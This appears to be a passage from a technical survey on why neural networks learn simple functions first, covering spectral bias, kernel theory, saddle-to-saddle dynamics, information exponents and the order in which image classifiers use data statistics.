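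The activation function can strengthen or weaken the bias toward low frequencies, depending on the size of the weights. With small weights, tanh networks produce very smooth functions, whereas ReLU adds kinks. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* used this smoothness to calculate functions in theoretical physics from a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one end and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy those conditions, yet small networks came within a few per cent of the known answers. Networks with tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU worked better than those with plain ReLU, whose results were less smooth. In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that random networks with large weights favour low frequencies more with ReLU than with tanh.

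A more direct way to change the order is to change the inputs. Instead of giving the network a number z, we can supply sin(2πkz) and cos(2πkz) for a range of frequencies k. A fast wave in z is then just one of the inputs, and fitting it requires only a linear rule. The kernel shows what this does to learning speed. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of these waves and we multiply the inputs of frequency k by a scale sₖ. Then

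K(z, z′) = Σₖ sₖ² · cos(2πk(z − z′))

and the eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to sₖ². With equal scales, gradient descent learns all frequencies at the same speed. If the scales increase with k, it learns high frequencies first.

But removing the bias entirely can ruin predictions on new inputs. Teney and colleagues built a network with fixed sine components and no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they call it "practically useless" because it lacks any preference for simple functions. In the aliasing example, waves of frequency 1 and 9 fit the same ten samples. If the two waves have equal scales and gradient descent starts from zero, it uses equal amounts of both, and the result fits every sample but is wrong between them.

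Unevenly spread training data can also change the order in which frequencies are learned. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks* assumed evenly spread points, but *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) extended the analysis to data whose density varies. The learning time for a wave of frequency k is then roughly k^d/p, where p is the local density of the data. On a circle, where d is 2, a wave of frequency 10 should take as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1 in a region with a hundredth of the density. In the 2020 paper's example, the network needed 40 passes to fit the slow variation in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast variation in the dense one. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) later proved that a form of the low-frequency preference persists when data are unevenly spread.

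Density matters for proxies because minority examples are scarce. If they occupy their own region of the input space, the kernel theory predicts that a network will be slow to learn even a simple pattern there.

Changing the loss function can also favour high frequencies. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k, so a squared error on derivatives gives the wave k² times as much weight. In the kernel regime, its learning rate then becomes ηλk². If λ is 1/k², the two factors cancel and the error shrinks at the same speed at every frequency. With second derivatives the weight is k⁴, and high frequencies should be learned first.

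Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations, use losses of this kind. Xu and colleagues report in their review that these networks still generally learn low frequencies first. A likely reason is that the exponential in the tanh formula eventually falls faster than any power of k grows. Higher derivatives can also make training unstable. For many equations, the Deep Ritz method uses a loss with one fewer derivative, which makes training more stable but slows convergence at high frequencies.

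### When the features change

In the kernel regime, the similarity between two inputs is fixed before training begins, so learning one part of a task cannot make a later part easier. Consider the "staircase" function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. For evenly distributed ±1 inputs, each term is an eigenfunction of the kernel of a standard fully connected network, so the error on x₁x₂x₃ would shrink at the same rate whether or not the target also contained x₁ and x₁x₂. Abbe and colleagues predict that SGD learns the staircase more easily than x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, but this advantage depends on features that change during training.

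*Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) separated the effects of a changing kernel from the simpler effects of finite size. The thesis studied shallow ReLU networks on the circle, first with the kernel frozen at its initial value. The difference from the ideal theory then shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n training points and 1/√m for m units, so quadrupling either number halves that source of error. The theory failed only when the kernel could change during training, and even then the preference for low frequencies remained. In small networks, the changing kernel reached a lower loss by strengthening its lowest frequencies, which made the preference stronger than the fixed kernel predicts. Kalvankar describes a formal theory of this changing kernel as the main open problem.

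Theory has a similar limit for image generators. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) solved the training equations for linear versions of diffusion models, which turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. "Spectral" here refers instead to the patterns along which the training images vary, and the linear models learn the patterns with the most variation first. Convolutional networks departed from this prediction, and for them the order did not carry over directly to whole images. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes newer analyses that extend from linear models to networks with random, fixed features, which are also kernel methods in the limit of infinite width.

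### Architecture or training?

A rival explanation is that gradient descent has little to do with the preference for simple functions, because most possible weight settings already produce simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made this argument in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough to sample extensively. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 10³⁸. If every function were equally likely, a sample of ten billion random weight settings would almost certainly contain no function twice.

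Some functions appeared repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their 128 outputs briefly. From the shape of the distribution, the researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample could show only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent, compared with 10⁻³⁸ if all functions were equally likely.

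Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested in 2018 whether trained networks follow the same distribution. Two optimisers, one of them Adam, found individual functions about as often as random sampling would if it were restricted to functions that fit the training data. The comparison only approximated random sampling, and plain SGD never fitted the training data in this task, so they called the evidence promising and said that the question needed much more work. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) ran the comparison on standard networks and datasets, found a close correlation, and concluded that SGD is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias".

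In 2024 Teney and colleagues identified parts of the architecture that influence this preference for simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, are both standard in modern networks, and both pushed networks with random weights towards simpler functions. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, pushed them towards more complex ones. Width made no difference. In an untrained version of the language model GPT-2, similar changes also altered how repetitive its text was.

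The team then tested whether these preferences affect trained networks. On a modular arithmetic task, ReLU networks fitted the training data for every version but generalised only on the one with the lowest frequency. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units solved the harder versions once the researchers had tuned a constant that multiplied each unit's input. A second test showed that an architecture's built-in preference can also influence which of two cues a network uses. Each image paired a handwritten digit with a band of colour, and both predicted the label. Small values of the constant, which favour simple functions, led networks to rely on the colour. At intermediate values they made better use of the digit, and at large values accuracy on the digit fell again.

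The strongest objection to the random-sampling argument comes from Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They drew random weights for a small convolutional network until they had 2,000 versions that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks averaged 82.8 per cent test accuracy, while SGD with standard starting weights reached 96.3 per cent. SGD had seemed to add almost nothing because it reached only 83.6 per cent with the starting weights used in an earlier study. Those weights were so large that the gradients were already tiny once the network had fitted the 16 images, and training nearly stopped.

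In Peleg and Hein's 2024 experiments, wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but randomly sampled networks gained almost nothing from width, so the benefit of width came from training. Deeper networks did worse under both methods, which means the harm from depth came from the architecture.

The experiment's main weakness is that Peleg and Hein could test only very small training sets. A random guess gets 16 yes-or-no labels right once in about 65,000 tries, and 32 labels right once in about four billion, so the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows.

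*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* extended the comparison between SGD and random sampling to 600 training images, using a method from statistical physics. Its algorithm moves through possible weight settings, favouring combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited less often, and uses the record of visits to estimate how many settings produce each combination. In three small architectures, on ten-class images of digits and clothing, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. This could reconcile the earlier results if training contributes more to generalisation when data are scarce and architecture contributes more when data are plentiful. However, the networks had only about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to two values.

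The random-sampling experiments cannot explain the order in which a network learns, because random sampling has no intermediate stages of learning. In the kernel account, this order depends on both architecture and training. The architecture and starting weights determine each eigenvalue λ, and gradient descent learns components with larger eigenvalues faster. A different training rule can remove these differences in speed without any change to the network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two rules on the same two-layer linear network. Starting from small weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, learns them all at once and at the same speed.

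## Linear rules before nonlinear ones

In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether networks begin by learning something close to a linear rule. They compared a network's answers with those of a linear classifier, which is easier than computing the frequencies of a function with thousands of inputs. Some later papers cite this work under the name of a co-author, Kalimeris.

### How much a linear rule explains

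Two classifiers with equal accuracy can be right about different examples, so the researchers needed a measure of overlap. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the correct label. I(F;Y) is the information that F carries about Y. With two equally common classes and the same error rate in each, it is 0 bits at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.19 bits at 75 per cent and 1 bit at 100 per cent. I(F;Y|L) is the information that F adds for someone who already knows L. The difference

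μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

Suppose both classifiers are 75 per cent accurate. If they always agree, F adds nothing to L, and the linear classifier explains all 0.19 bits. If their mistakes are independent, their predictions together carry 0.33 bits, so F adds 0.14 bits to L and μ is only about 0.05. Even unrelated classifiers therefore overlap somewhat, because both tend to be right. To allow for this, Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated μ for a random classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one.

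They trained networks on four yes-or-no tasks, using plain SGD with a small learning rate. In the artificial task, the label was the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where x was a list of 100 random numbers and w and w′ were perpendicular directions. The shares below are from the moment the network first matched the linear classifier's performance.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier (%) | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
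|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10: animals or objects | 75 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10: first five or last five classes | 58 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial sine task | 80 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-five-or-last-five task, but the appendix is more plausible, because a random classifier that is right only 58 per cent of the time can explain almost nothing.

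The evidence is weakest for MNIST, where a random classifier already explains half of the network's success. The contrast is largest for the first-five-or-last-five task, but many linear classifiers do about equally well on it, so the researchers chose one that imitated the network. That choice favours a high share, although there was no guarantee that a linear rule could imitate the network. By the time the networks matched the linear classifier, it explained only about three quarters to four fifths of their success.

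After this point the networks became more accurate than any linear classifier, but μ stayed close to I(L;Y), even when training continued until they fitted every training example. This means the networks kept what they shared with the linear rule as they learned more. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a version of this for a small model in which one input gives the right label with probability 1 − p and the other inputs are useful only for memorising individual examples. If training starts near the simple rule, SGD eventually fits the whole training set, but accuracy on new examples approaches 1 − p.

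This result depends on where training starts. One experiment started with two networks that had 88 per cent training accuracy. One had taken 100 ordinary SGD steps, while the other had learned the training data together with randomly labelled points. Further training made the second network fit the training data, but its accuracy on new data did not improve.

To look beyond linear rules, the team also trained an 18-layer network on the first-five-or-last-five task and measured how much of its early success smaller convolutional networks could explain. A two-layer network explained 0.68, against 0.20 for a random classifier of equal accuracy. A six-layer network explained 0.72, against 0.40 for its random classifier. The stages were less distinct with the six-layer network, and the team notes that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

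A network can have a high score early in training without being linear. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a network on points that lay almost on a line, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A linear rule explained the network's predictions well, but after a few hundred steps the network's decision boundary was strongly curved wherever there were no data.

### Why learning comes in steps

Nakkiran and colleagues left open why networks behave this way. Deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function, provide part of an answer. With two layers, the output is y = W₂W₁x. Such a network learns the parts of a task one after another, although it can only represent linear functions and so cannot show a change from linear to nonlinear rules. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out exactly when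 it learns each part.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into modes, each pairing one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs. If the inputs identify animals and the outputs list their properties, one mode might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly its two patterns vary together.

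If the modes do not interfere with each other, we can follow each one with two numbers. Let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network reproduces the mode with strength ab, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps and time measured in suitable units, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

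The size of each weight limits how fast the other can grow. If both start at the same small value, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because u is close to s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·exp(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half its final height when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

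t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final height at time ln(3,999)/8 ≈ 1.04 and the weak one at ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

| Strength of mode | Time to 10% of final height | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the strong mode has reached 90 per cent of its final value, the weak one has reached little more than 1 per cent of its own. The loss therefore drops, stays nearly level for a while, and drops again.

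These delayed steps arise because two layers multiply each other. A single layer of weights trained on the same data would follow du/dt = s − u, so every mode would reach half height at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength. In the kernel regime, too, each pattern of error starts to shrink at once and shrinks fastest at the beginning.

Smaller starting weights separate the steps further. If u₀ is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the half-height times rise to 1.90 and 6.91, but each mode still takes as long to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The effect is stronger in deeper networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) summarises earlier results in which the wait before the first step grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀ with two layers of weights, and as a power of 1/u₀ with more. According to the 2013 equations, making u₀ a thousand times smaller makes the wait about ten times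 longer with three layers.

The formula assumes a special starting point at which the modes do not interact. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights, on a task with 32 items and 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The predicted and simulated curves matched reasonably well. A network with tanh units also followed the predicted curves on this task, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

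### From one saddle to the next

When a and b are both zero, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. The point is a saddle, not a minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Once the network has learned the strong mode but not the weak one, it is close to another saddle. Training that passes near one saddle after another is called saddle-to-saddle learning. The saddles slow gradient descent but don't trap it, because linear networks have no local minima that are worse than the best solution.

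*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) makes this pattern precise. As the starting weights shrink, the wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1 over their size, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derived how the random noise of SGD acts on each mode and found that the steps remain and the pattern changes little. The noise along a mode also peaks before the network has completely learned it, so in principle the noise contains information about what the network is currently learning.

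Nonlinear networks have similar saddles, for a reason that doesn't depend on the task. If a network with one hidden unit has reduced the loss as far as it can, adding a second ReLU unit whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. The point is therefore stationary for the wider network too, but it is usually a saddle because using the second unit would lower the loss. Units with identical weights also keep the wider network simple for a time, because they receive identical updates and so continue to act as one.

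Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) built a general account on these observations in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They define a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. This means few modes in a linear network and few kinks (places where the slope changes) in a ReLU network. The units are kernels, small filters applied across an image, in a convolutional network, and attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input, in an attention-based network.

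The reason for the delay between steps depends on the architecture. In a two-layer linear network, all units grow fastest along the strongest mode in the data, as in the calculation above. In a simplified form of attention, the unit that starts with the largest weights pulls ahead of the others. The rule dv/dt = v² shows why. Its solution is

v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.04. The first unit's lead has grown from 25 per cent to 2,500 per cent.

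This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units had little effect on the plateaus of a linear network, which depend on the data. In the attention model, extra heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but only shortened the attention model's plateaus.

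The account also explains an exception, in which a two-layer tanh network learns a linear rule first but need not learn everything else in distinct steps. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights starts by behaving like a linear network. It learns a linear rule first as long as the label has some linear correlation with the inputs. Its later training need not pass from saddle to saddle, because lined-up tanh units of different sizes do not continue to act as one.

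Researchers have worked out parts of the sequence for ReLU networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies two-layer networks with a smoothed ReLU and small starting weights. It proves that early in training the units that matter cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. For data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias toward few directions became stronger late in training, so a network's features do not necessarily grow more varied during training. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that standard two-layer ReLU networks learn in stages under gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, but the proof requires all training inputs to be perpendicular to each other.

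In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed the fastest route by which a deep network leaves the first saddle. On this route, the layers closer to the output are nearly rank one, meaning that each passes on essentially a single pattern, and their ReLU units have little nonlinear effect. The first few layers can be more complex. In one example, the first layer needs two patterns, while all later layers need only one. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks then visit a series of saddles at which the later layers carry more and more patterns, but they prove results only about the escape from the first saddle.

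Most of these proofs assume small starting weights and very small weight updates, which practical training often lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that medium-sized starting weights made the plateaus less pronounced, although the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random weights, the theory does not in general predict stepwise learning. Well-tuned training can also remove the influence of the starting scale, as it did in the image classifiers of Das and colleagues. Their experiment measured final accuracy, not the order of learning, so it doesn't rule out stepwise learning, but it suggests that formulas based on the starting scale may be a poor guide to such training.

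### How many examples a feature needs

The deep linear network learns strong correlations before weak ones. Features with no linear correlation with the label need a different calculation. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied how many examples SGD needs to find a hidden direction in the data when it uses each example once.

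Suppose each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = g(z), where z is the input's position along one hidden direction. A single unit has to turn its weights towards that direction. With random starting weights, its overlap m with the hidden direction is only about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d is 100.

The function g determines how strongly the examples push the unit in the right direction. We can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials: z, then z² − 1, then z³ − 3z, and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent k is the order of the first non-constant polynomial that appears in g. Near the start, the push towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(k−1), so it has full strength from the beginning when k = 1, but when k = 3 it is proportional to m², which is 0.01 when d is 100.

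A single example gives a very noisy estimate of this push. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise to about 1/√n, so a push of size m^(k−1) becomes visible when n reaches about

1/m^(2(k−1)) = d^(k−1)

This rough argument gives the right power of d for k ≥ 3. Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2020 that SGD needs on the order of d examples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors.

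| Label | Information exponent | Examples needed | With d = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | d | 100 |
| z³ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | d·log d | 460 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 10,000 |

The labels z³ and z³ − 3z are both cubic, but the second takes about 100 times as many examples to learn, so the degree of a function does not determine how hard it is to learn. Because z³ rises with z, a linear rule predicts it fairly well, and SGD can use that linear part to find the direction. Subtracting 3z removes exactly this part.

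An information exponent of 1 means that a linear rule already does better than chance. In this setting, SGD learns quickly when a linear rule partly predicts the function, even if the full function is curved. For higher exponents, SGD uses nearly all the examples to find the hidden direction. Once the unit clearly overlaps with that direction, it needs at most on the order of d more examples to finish learning. The loss therefore stays on a long plateau and then falls quickly.

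### Earlier parts as steps to later ones

Most tasks involve more than one direction, and the network can use what it has learned about one to find another. Abbe and colleagues extend the information exponent to this case with a measure called the leap. For inputs of +1 or −1, the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3.

Suppose a unit's weights all start at about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. The gradient that a term in the target produces on the weight of one of its inputs is roughly proportional to the product of the unit's weights on the term's other inputs. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, this factor is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each of the three weights. In the staircase, the term x₁ contains no other input, so its factor is 1 from the start. Once the weight of x₁ has grown to about 1, the term x₁x₂ acts on the weight of x₂ with a factor of about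 1. When that weight has grown too, x₁x₂x₃ does the same for the weight of x₃.

| Weight on | Push from product alone, at start | Push from staircase, at start | Push from staircase, once x₁ is large | Push from staircase, once x₁ and x₂ are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01 | 1 | – | – |
| x₂ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | – |
| x₃ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

By the same noise argument, detecting a push of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. With one new example per step, this matches the conjectured d² steps for the product alone, compared with about d = 100 steps for the staircase.

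Adding one intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the number of training steps. A product of six inputs has a leap of 6 and should take about d⁵ steps, or 10 billion when d = 100 inputs. If the target also contains the product of the first three inputs, the leap falls to 3 and the estimate falls to d², or 10,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues (2023) compare this to a curriculum in which simpler material prepares the learner for harder material, except that SGD finds the order itself.

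In their simulation, the target function had 100 inputs and four terms: x₁, and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. A two-layer network with 300 units learned the terms in that order, and the test error fell in stages with plateaus between them. According to the theory, with d inputs, the first term takes about d training steps. The next two take about d³ each because each adds four new inputs, and the last takes about d⁴ because it adds five.

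The kernel regime provides no such help because its features stay fixed. With d inputs, a kernel method needs at least on the order of d^D examples or fixed features to learn a degree-D target that depends on only a few of those inputs. For D = 3 and d = 100, that is a million for both the staircase and the product. Even when the features can change, the network must be able to find the first term. The XOR of two inputs, for instance, has a leap of 2, while a single-input proxy has a leap of 1.

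The general claim is still a conjecture, and the version that Abbe and colleagues proved in 2023 applies only to two-layer networks with smooth activation functions. Their proof also relies on a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately and limits the size of the weights. For step-by-step learning, it covers only sequences in which the leaps grow as training proceeds. The conjecture also allows for rare exceptions, such as functions with a leap of 1 whose coefficients cancel in a way that prevents fast learning.

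### Using the same examples again

These counts assume that SGD minimises the squared error and uses each example once. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) confirms them under those conditions, proving that plain SGD needs roughly d^(k−1) steps when the information exponent k is 2 or more. But a small change to the training procedure can make a hard function much easier to learn. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch of examples twice is enough for many functions.

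When a network trains on an example, its output on that example changes by an amount that depends on the label. If it trains on the same example again, the update therefore contains higher powers of the label, which can have a linear part even if the label has none. In the earlier example y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, so a linear rule cannot predict y. But the average of y³·z is 324, because y has the same sign as z when z is far from zero, and cubing y gives these extreme cases more weight.

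The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that it is 2 for polynomials that are unchanged when z changes sign, and 1 for all others. A suitable method can therefore learn z³ − 3z from a number of examples roughly proportional to d instead of d². *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that changing the loss function or learning rate can also make the lower exponent apply. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes the information exponent and the leap as "not a fundamental obstruction to learning".

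The order in which a network learns nonlinear features thus depends on how often it trains on each example as well as on the features themselves. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studied a label that stays the same when z changes sign. Training on the whole dataset at every step needed fewer examples than a single pass, but repetition could not give the network a linear rule to learn first, because no transformation of such a label has a linear part.

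## Averages and correlations before finer structure in image classifiers

The theory of plateaus and exponents mostly assumes that the inputs are pure noise, so all the structure lies in the rule that assigns the labels. In photographs, the inputs have structure too. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and pictures of ships usually contain a lot of blue. A classifier can use any of these regularities to guess the class, and the distributional simplicity bias concerns the order in which it uses them.

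In images, the averages describe single pixels, and the covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Edges and shapes depend largely on correlations among three or more pixels. A Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, has no structure beyond its averages and covariances, so researchers can use it to make artificial data that match real images only in those statistics.

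Refinetti and colleagues (posted 2022, published 2023) conjectured that any model with adjustable weights that is trained to classify with SGD will use statistics of increasingly high order as training proceeds.

### A straight boundary that turns

The conjecture came from a study of a single artificial neuron with a smooth S-shaped activation function. Two of its inputs place each example in one of two rectangles, one per class, and the other inputs are noise. In the plane of the rectangles, the neuron's decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, so training can only rotate it.

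Suppose one class fills the rectangle with x₁ from −2 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 2, and the other fills the rectangle with x₁ from −4 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 0. The horizontal line x₂ = 0 separates them perfectly. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

We can split the average gradient into terms that contain more and more weights. The term with no weights is proportional to the average of label times input, which gives the difference between the class averages, m = (2, 2). The neuron's weights therefore grow in this direction first. The next term contains one weight and products of two inputs, so it brings in the covariances. The two terms balance when the weights point along

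w ∝ C⁻¹m

where C is the covariance matrix within each class. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical rule that gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely scattered. In the example, the variances are 3 along x₁ and 1/3 along x₂, so w points along (2/3, 6), or equivalently (1, 9).

The term with two weights adds nothing new in this symmetric task. The term with three weights contains products of four inputs and gives the first correction that depends on more than averages and covariances. According to the formula Refinetti and colleagues derived, the correction here points along (1, 81), which turns the boundary closer to horizontal.

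| Statistics the neuron uses | Direction of weights | Slope of boundary | Accuracy in the example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | (1, 1) | −1 | 83.3 |
| Averages and covariances | (1, 9) | −1/9 | 98.1 |
| Full distribution | (0, 1) | 0 | 100 |

In their 2022 simulations, the neuron's weights turned first towards the difference of averages, then towards the linear discriminant, and finally towards the perfect boundary. The team also trained the neuron on two Gaussian copies of the rectangles, one matching only their averages and the other matching their covariances as well. All three versions of the neuron had the same test error at first. The version trained on the averages-only copy stopped improving first, and the one trained on the copy with matching covariances levelled off at the linear discriminant's error. Only the version trained on the real rectangles reached zero error.

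The neuron computes a linear rule throughout training, but more of the data's structure comes to determine the direction of the line. This order therefore differs from the change from linear to nonlinear rules that Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

The number of examples had a similar effect to training time. With few examples, the neuron did equally well on the rectangles whether it had trained on them or on the fuller Gaussian copy. Training on the rectangles themselves worked better only when there were more examples.

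### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

The neuron's equations do not apply even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues studied larger networks by varying the training data. They trained one network on real CIFAR-10 photographs and another, with the same starting weights, on artificial images that preserved only some of the photographs' statistics. They then tested both on real photographs. If the two are equally accurate, the first network has not yet gained any advantage from the extra structure in the real images.

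A Gaussian for each class provides a copy with the right averages and covariances. No equivalent copy stops at third-order statistics, because any distribution with non-zero structure at third order also has some at higher orders. The team therefore used image generators. For one copy, they trained a separate Wasserstein generative adversarial network (WGAN) on each class. A WGAN learns to make images while a second network compares them with real ones. The team chose WGANs because ordinary adversarial networks made attractive images with the wrong covariances. Another copy, taken from other researchers' earlier work, consisted of diffusion model images labelled by a separate classifier.

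The main test used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with connections that skip layers.

| Training images | Statistics they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | Averages and covariances of each class | About 50 |
| WGAN copy | Also some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Diffusion-model copy | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

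With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set, and 2,000 steps make about five of the 200 passes through it. The stage in which averages and covariances were enough was therefore very short, and it is the only stage in the table that corresponds to a definite order. The other two rows show that more realistic copies matched for longer, but they don't show that the network learned third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

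The curves suggest that a network does not learn all the statistics of one order before moving on to the next. The WGAN and diffusion-model copies probably differ in their third- or fourth-order statistics, but the accuracies of networks trained on them were similar until about step 1,000. If the networks had begun to use all of these statistics after step 50, the accuracies should have diverged soon afterwards. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order structure mattered at that point.

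The 2022 experiments showed the same general order in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines them through attention. Training on the Gaussian copy eventually gave the two-layer network better results on real photographs than training on the WGAN copy did. For such a simple network, exact averages and covariances seem to matter more than the higher-order structure that a WGAN adds. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better with the WGAN copy.

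The team also tested whether the network goes from using one Gaussian per class to several, rather than using higher-order structure within each class. They merged the ten classes into two groups and made two copies of the data, one with a single Gaussian per group and the other with one per original class. LeNet's accuracy on real images stopped matching both copies after the same number of steps, which counts against this explanation. Later in training, the copy with one Gaussian per original class gave better results.

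The evidence was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the team made only a Gaussian copy. A two-layer network and LeNet initially did as well with the copy as with the real images, but for deeper networks the results diverged very early. Inaccuracies in the copy may partly explain this. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and 1,024 pixels in each colour channel, so estimates of the covariances are rough. The team did not test ImageNet, which would have required a generator for each of its 1,000 classes.

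### Starting from ImageNet weights

Networks may learn in this order because their random starting weights obscure higher-order structure. A unit with random weights adds up many inputs, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to look Gaussian. The distribution of its output would then depend on little beyond the averages and covariances of the inputs.

To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its weights were large and strongly correlated, so the argument about random sums did not apply. They then trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 or one of its copies. The pretrained network learned much faster than the same architecture with random weights and reached a higher final accuracy, about 88 per cent instead of 85. As before, the more realistic a copy was, the longer a network trained on it matched one trained on CIFAR-10.

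Random starting weights are therefore not necessary for this order. This is surprising because the ImageNet network had already learned to recognise objects, so one might expect it to use shapes immediately. Perhaps it first had to learn how its existing features relate to the new classes, and averages and covariances gave the quickest improvement. The experiment covers only one architecture and one pair of datasets, both of photographs, and training changed every layer of the network.

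### Grafting and deleting statistics

Two networks can have the same accuracy but get different images right, so matching accuracy curves are only indirect evidence of what a network uses. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real photographs and altering the test images.

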